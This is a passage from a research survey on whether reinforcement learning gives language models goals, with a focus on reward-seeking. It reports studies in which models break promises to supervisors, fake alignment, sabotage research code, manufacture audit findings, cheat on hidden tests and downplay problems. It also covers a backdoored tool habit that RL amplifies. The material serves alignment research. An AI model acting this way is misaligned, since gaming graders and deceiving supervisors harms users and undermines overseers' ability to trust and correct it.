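They give two reasons to expect that the characters supply most of the agency. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing its ability to imitate goal-directed people is easier than building a new kind of agency. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, but in their experience the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially.

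Critics reply that strong optimization may not be limited to selecting among humanlike characters. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, argues that if training only did that, models' written reasoning should stay humanlike, yet it can become less readable and less faithful under heavy reinforcement learning. The post accepts that weaker training may look like persona selection and raises the question of where the change occurs. However, unreadable reasoning is limited evidence about goals, because a model could reason in strange shorthand and still have the same goals as a helpful assistant.

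*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* gives a different reason for doubt. Reinforcement learning now uses about as much computation as pretraining, or more, on data unlike the pretraining text, so the character may drift far from where it started. In a LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, a commenter cites the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, in which scaled-up reinforcement learning distorts the existing character instead of selecting another. Marks and colleagues themselves note that networks with random starting weights, which have no characters to draw on, have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone.

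### Goals in agents without pretraining

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small vision networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. An agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Each agent trained on one object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second object for another 3 million. The basic set contained 108 agents, each with a different training sequence, and a larger set added distracting objects.

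The researchers then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. There were 276 pairs, with 100 attempts at each. Training had never required the agents to choose between two objects that both differed from their goal, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = σ(score<sub>A</sub> − score<sub>B</sub>)

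where σ is the sigmoid function. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that carried over to situations they had never practised.

Training history affected these preferences. Agents valued objects that resembled their goal, by shape more than by color. They still placed some value on features of the first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more, and they learned to value the second goal's new features less. A simulation of how training changes about ten hidden variables, with settings fitted once for all agents, predicted much of this. Settings fitted only on agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the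 order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a small effect.

This is closer to a lasting aim than anything the disturbance tests measure. But the maze task supplied the missing premise, because every episode in a stage rewarded the same object and the agent received no instructions that could have named another. Language agents are rewarded for a different outcome in nearly every episode, and the prompt states that outcome. Brown and Young also tested only mazes, with one kind of network, one training algorithm and a single training run per sequence. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can produce consistent preferences without pretrained characters when the same outcome is rewarded throughout, but it doesn't show how often training on varied tasks would do so. "What trained language models show about learned goals" covers measurements on language models.

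### If training only reweights

All of these accounts are compatible with the claim that reinforcement learning only reweights behaviors the model already has. In the *Physics of RL* equations, reward-seeking is present in 1% of attempts from the start, so training never creates it. In the experiment with years, the character that came to dominate was already in the fine-tuning data. Even so, a tendency that was rare in the base model became the normal behavior. A tendency that appears in one attempt in a thousand would probably not show up in 300 test attempts on the base model.

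The claim does imply one limit, because the model learns only from the attempts sampled during training. Even when a very rare tendency appears in a successful attempt, that attempt shares the credit with any others in its group that succeeded. Very rare tendencies are therefore likely to stay rare unless they help on hard tasks, where the other attempts fail.

Reweighting also makes some changes predictable. *CriticHack* (2026) examined robot policies that were rewarded by a model that judges images and that sometimes learned to handle the wrong object. Before training, one can compare the average reward of attempts that show a behavior with the average reward of all attempts. Across a set of drawer tasks, this difference correlated at 0.80 with how much wrong-object behavior changed in training, while a standard measure of how well the reward distinguished successes from wrong-object attempts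 correlated at only 0.10. In a cube-stacking task, predictions made before training held in all three arrangements tested. The method works only if the behavior appears in the starting policy's attempts and someone recognizes it there. Picking up the wrong cube is easy to recognize, but an aim that affects behavior only outside training would not show up in the comparison.

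## What trained language models show about learned goals

An agent that wants reward should behave differently once it believes that its grader rewards something else, while an agent that only wants to finish its task should not. In 2026, several teams looked for such differences in trained language models. Most compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, or after more and less of it. To show that interaction itself gives a model a goal, researchers would need to train two copies on the same tasks for the same reward, with only one copy receiving responses from an environment. None of these teams ran that comparison, though one experiment on tool-using agents came fairly close.

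### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A coding model that always writes clear, honest code may do so because the user wants such code or because the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards it. Both motives produce the same code as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behavior changed to match. The paper, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

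Stating a new fact in the prompt may not change a capable model's beliefs, because the model may doubt the fact or recognize a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see. When the researchers described a conflict between grader and user to GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style. They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model further on invented articles, memos and papers that take some false claim for granted. Each set of claims had about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, because a model that read about other models obeying their graders might copy them.

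Teaching a model one new belief is not enough to show which goal it has learned. If a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers saw inferences like this in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and started using them.

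So they put two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another authority D prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = R(G<sub>f</sub>, D<sub>¬f</sub>) − R(G<sub>¬f</sub>, D<sub>f</sub>)

where R is the share of a copy's answers that have feature f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that sides with the other authority has a negative gap, and a model indifferent to both has a gap near zero.

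The researchers chose three coding style choices with no correct answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch its errors or stop at them. The rival authorities were the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. To average over features, the team converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit. For example, a rise from 90% to 99% is only nine percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by 11.

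The team tested the method on models whose motives they knew. They fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership, and on short Python tasks the measure identified the right authority each time. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also covers two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The hacker based on gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, which means the unmodified model already leaned toward the grader. A hacker based on Kimi K2.5 shifted far less, consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned hacking more weakly.

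### A reasoning model at different points in training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They averaged the gap over 14 coding evaluations, ten of them agentic tasks with some bearing on alignment. The gap tended to rise from early to late checkpoints, more on some evaluations than on others. Gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers conclude that training mainly made the model more sensitive to the grader rather than to authorities in general.

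Alternatively, the early checkpoint may have favored the grader just as much but been worse at connecting facts from its documents to the task. Its grader gap would then be smaller, and the gaps between authorities the model did not favor would be near zero at every stage. Recall of the implanted facts was low in some environments, even after the team adjusted the documents to improve it.

The effect was largest in a test of honesty called Broken Promises Coding. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needs that tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

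| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. A second test, in which the model is worse off unless it falsifies a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

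Before seeing any new documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed almost nothing, as if the model had already assumed it. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general.

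These results bear on the distinction between competent persistence, a preference for reward and a lasting aim. An agent with only persistence would break its promise equally often whatever it believed about the grader, so the late checkpoint had something more, which looked like a preference for reward. But Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that earn approval to protect some other goal, and the two would act alike in this test. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list the team published afterwards, includes the question of whether reward-seeking models are harder to align, and describes the case for worry as strongest for models of the second kind.

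The team also counted how often the model wrote about its grader. On their reward-seeking tests, the two o3 checkpoints did so in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. These rates differed little between the checkpoints, although sensitivity to beliefs about the grader rose steeply between them on the honesty test, so written reasoning is evidently a poor measure of how much the grader influences a model.

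Højmark and colleagues cite related signs that Anthropic has reported in its own models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of attention to the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. These findings show a model keeping track of its grader, which it could do without adopting the grader's goals.

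The o3 comparison varies the amount of reinforcement learning but does not separate practice on single answers from practice with tools, so it cannot show whether interaction contributed. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training because guessing what a grader wants increases reward in many environments. *Physics of RL* bases its equations on the same assumption.

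### The attempt on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program verifies the answers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used these checkpoints to repeat the experiment during a course in alignment research. Like the original team, vigji used synthetic documents to teach the model the preferences of its grader and of others, such as users or the law. The original effect did not appear, since more RLVR did not shift Olmo toward its grader's preferences.

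Several differences between the two models could explain this. The o3 trend appeared over a long run at a leading laboratory, and Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning for a preference to form. RLVR did change how Olmo handles tests, however. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, which has the same training except for about three more weeks of RLVR. The longer-trained model remarked about twice as often that someone might be evaluating it, though noticing a test does not imply wanting to please whoever grades it.

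Earlier training may also matter, as the accounts of starting tendencies would predict. In pretraining, about 1% of Olmo's responses mentioned being evaluated. Supervised fine-tuning pushed the figure much higher, and preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought it back down. RLVR then raised it again. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training. If preference optimization weakened the tendency that would have grown into reward-seeking, RLVR had less to strengthen in Olmo.

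The null result could also come from the method. Højmark and colleagues warn that their measure works only if the model's own idea of a grader resembles the one in the documents, and they expect this to hold better in more capable models. Their known cases were variants of a 120-billion-parameter model. A small model might absorb the documents and still fail to connect "the grader" with its own situation. Running the test on a copy of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader would help show whether the test can detect reward-seeking in a model of that size. If it failed to, the null result would be only weak evidence that the original model does not seek reward.

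Environment interaction might also explain the difference between o3 and Olmo, if o3 practised with tools and Olmo mostly answered in one turn. But the two models differ in so many other ways that comparing them provides almost no evidence for this.

### Reward hacking and wider misbehavior

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model may learn to mark every difficult test as one to skip, which is a reward hack, without considering what its grader will reward. A reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that good behavior earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues still think that models with varied and sophisticated hacks are more likely to be reward-seekers, and the large gap in Redwood's gpt-oss-120b hacker is consistent with this view.

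Models can learn to hack a reward without an environment that responds to their actions. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) trained models on puzzles that ask for a logical rule explaining a set of labeled examples. The verifier checked only whether the answer gave each example its correct label. Trained models stopped looking for rules and listed the labels one by one. The tasks appear to be single-turn, so the cause was the weak verifier rather than interaction.

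Some models that learn to hack also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned, and sabotage research code when working as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts improved its behavior in chats, but the misbehavior continued in agentic tasks.

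*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found a weaker version of the effect in open models. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents was among the most misaligned. The most extreme examples came from models that had read about the hacks in their prompts, although some of the document-trained models misbehaved more often. Misalignment was more common in runs where the model reasoned openly about the hack. One Olmo model became broadly misaligned through reward hacking, while another showed no growth in reward-seeking through RLVR, so what a model practises seems to matter a good deal.

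In MacDiarmid and colleagues' most informative result, a model whose training prompt presented cheating as acceptable still cheated but did not develop most of the wider misbehavior. The actions and rewards were similar with and without this wording. Only what cheating implied about the model changed, since cheating against instructions suggests a different sort of character than cheating with permission. This supports Marks and colleagues' view that training selects a character. Højmark and colleagues caution that such prompts only partly reduce the problem.

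The experiment does not isolate the effect of interaction, because its main comparisons were between models that did and did not learn to cheat, and between prompts that did and did not allow cheating. Other work shows that a model's tendency to reward-hack can also change without reinforcement learning. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed Claude's tendency to reward-hack without demonstrating it. The models then hacked more or less often, depending on the texts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed verifier. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, gpt-oss models more often used other exploits they had not been trained on, whether or not the prompt asked them to.

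Long agentic training can produce its own kinds of reward hacking. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models over many turns and report hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, then for detecting a behavior they had planted in the target model's instructions. In both cases the auditor cheated, by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established.

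Hacking largely went away when Rosu and Wang changed the reward but kept the many-turn setting. They had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and in half of each batch there was nothing to find in the target. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never raised false alarms. Their experiment is evidence against the idea that long interaction leads to hacking regardless of how the reward works, but it did not test whether the auditor had acquired a goal.

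How much such hacking reveals about goals remains contested. One forum essay takes the position in its title, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. A commenter agreed that the evidence counted against models being pure reward optimizers. They doubted, for example, that o3 would take over its own reward signal if it could, and thought it wanted to "solve the task" only in certain coding settings. But the commenter also thought that reinforcement learning might turn capable models into partial fitness-seekers, which would be unsafe for similar reasons. The later o3 measurements support part of this view. On coding and honesty tests, o3 followed its grader over its developer, but the tests don't establish how it would act without a grader.

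### Rewarding good conduct

If narrow bad behavior can spread, narrow good behavior might too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation. They trained one copy only on OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mix with invented conversations designed to reward 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in twelve domains from health to engineering.

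In one conversation, a manager wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots made brighter before an important visit in 50 minutes, and the brightness is set in the robots' firmware. A good response avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain. It first looks for a way to do without new firmware. If there is none, it updates only a few robots that are charging, with a plan for undoing the change. Each conversation has its own list of criteria for the grader.

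On held-out conversations of the same kind, the copy with the extra data scored 0.61, against 0.41 for the baseline. The researchers also ran 53 independently built evaluations covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. That copy did better on 44 of them, and its average lead was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and there was a significant decline on 3. The tests overlap somewhat in what they measure, so the 44 improvements are not fully independent evidence. Across OpenAI's models, a single factor explains 28% of the variation in alignment scores, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance.

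The researchers ran two controls to check whether the model improved only because its training covered the tests' subjects. When the extra 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code and of deception in written reasoning. When they left out every health and science conversation, the model still improved on health evaluations. The trained model also resisted harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning better than the baseline, though Jagadeesh and colleagues say the reasons need further work.

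The rewarded conversations had no tools, yet the model became less deceptive in a test of tool use. So a small amount of reward for conduct in conversation can change how a model behaves as an agent. The study doesn't isolate the effect of environment interaction, because the other 95% of training, including any agentic training, was the same for both copies.

More basically, it is uncertain what the model learned. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker will score well on alignment evaluations if it believes that graders reward aligned behavior. The extra training could have taught the model to value honesty or taught it that honesty earns reward, and the results of the 53 evaluations would be much the same. Jagadeesh and colleagues' result on harmful fine-tuning is some evidence that the model learned to value honesty, because a lesson about what graders reward should be easier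 to overwrite. Applying the contrastive method to both copies would test this directly. If the model had learned to value honesty, telling it that the grader now rewards task completion should make little difference.

An outside replication had mixed results. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own conversations and trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved on traits in new domains and on alignment benchmarks, and it held up better against prompts that gave it a bad persona. Two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small, improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for these models and that the models had less room to improve. If they are right, the size of the effect depends heavily on how a model behaves before this training.

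### Measuring what makes a trait spread

These studies show traits rising and falling during training but mostly leave open which pressures were responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework against measurements from several training pipelines and models. Part of the work evaluates anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from covertly pursuing goals of their own. Apollo wants developers to be able to identify the pressure that spreads a misaligned trait and remove it, instead of training against the symptoms.

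The covariance equation that Soubki and colleagues applied to language models gives the total effect of selection on a trait, but separating the causes would help in cases such as reward-seeking. Suppose that reasoning about the grader becomes more common over a training run. The total effect of selection would be the same under two different explanations. The reasoning may earn more reward by finding flaws in the tests, in which case fixing the tests should stop the growth. Or careful attempts may both succeed more and mention the tests more, so that the reasoning spreads alongside care, as agreement with hints spread alongside correct answers in Soubki and colleagues' experiment. In that case, fixing the tests would change little.

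Soubki and colleagues score an output using only its prompt and text, so their scores would not reflect a motive that doesn't show in the text. The contrastive method avoids this problem by measuring how a model behaves under different beliefs, but it requires fine-tuning two new copies of the model for every comparison.

### When a tool's replies stay in the weights

The security study *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to isolating what an environment contributes. Supervised fine-tuning first gave agents built on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 a tendency to consult an outside tool that someone else controlled. The planted behavior then almost never appeared, with a success rate of at most 0.2%. Because the tool could supply correct answers, consulting it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning,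 with no change to its data or rewards, raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on others.

A rare tendency had become common, and a researcher who compared the two models without knowing it had been planted might have concluded that training created it.

When the tool's replies were slanted, such as by favoring certain brands, the trained model kept the slant in later use, even when it made no tool calls. The task did not call for a brand preference, and the slant came from text that the environment had returned. So an observation can leave a lasting preference, and the argument that agents differ from single-turn models depends on this. The preference may form as Yuan and colleagues' file-system probe suggests, with the agent repeating part of an observation in its own words and training reinforcing those words.

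A preference for a brand, however, falls far short of a goal that an agent plans toward. The experimenters also chose the tool's replies to produce this preference, so the experiment shows that an environment can change a model's preferences, but not how often ordinary environments do. The preference would be stronger evidence that interaction matters if a copy trained on the same tasks with neutral replies lacked it.

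### Agents at work

Persistence is harder to distinguish from reward-seeking outside controlled experiments. In tests before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, the evaluation group METR found that the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. Either an agent trying to finish the task or one seeking a high score could have behaved this way. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions too broadly, and said that this might be benign over-persistence.

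Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehavior of current models is still "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Its examples are writing the expected test results directly into a program, training on test data and downplaying problems. The essay notes that models seem especially likely to misbehave on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they cannot succeed without cheating or lying. That explanation does not require a goal beyond the task, since a highly persistent agent with no honest way to succeed would also cheat or lie.

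Redwood Research thinks the main near-term risk is fitness-seekers that do good work only where somebody can check it. It also warns that an agent's motives may change after training. A goal might arise in one copy of a model by chance, or because somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task, and then spread to other copies through shared notes, memory or context. Fitness-seekers may be especially likely to pick up such a goal, since many of them have modest goals limited to their current task. If motives can change this way, measuring them at first deployment would not show what they will be a month later.

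The essay's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself Mecha-Hitler on the social network X. Redwood Research describes this as a character trait that began by accident and then spread. A trait can spread through shared context without further training, because the weights stay the same and only the text that each copy reads changes. When researchers measure learned goals, a difference between two trained agents may therefore come from what each has just read, unless the researchers give both the same history.

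What an agent reads from other agents could also affect its later training. An agent that cheats in one attempt in a thousand gives GRPO almost nothing to reinforce, but it might cheat much more often after watching a teammate cheat successfully. If the grader accepts the result, training then strengthens cheating after a teammate has cheated. Some of the change may carry over to histories without a cheating teammate, as behavior that Yuan and colleagues trained with hints carried over to histories without hints. Developers who train agents in groups could test this prediction by comparing how often an agent cheats alone before and after such training.
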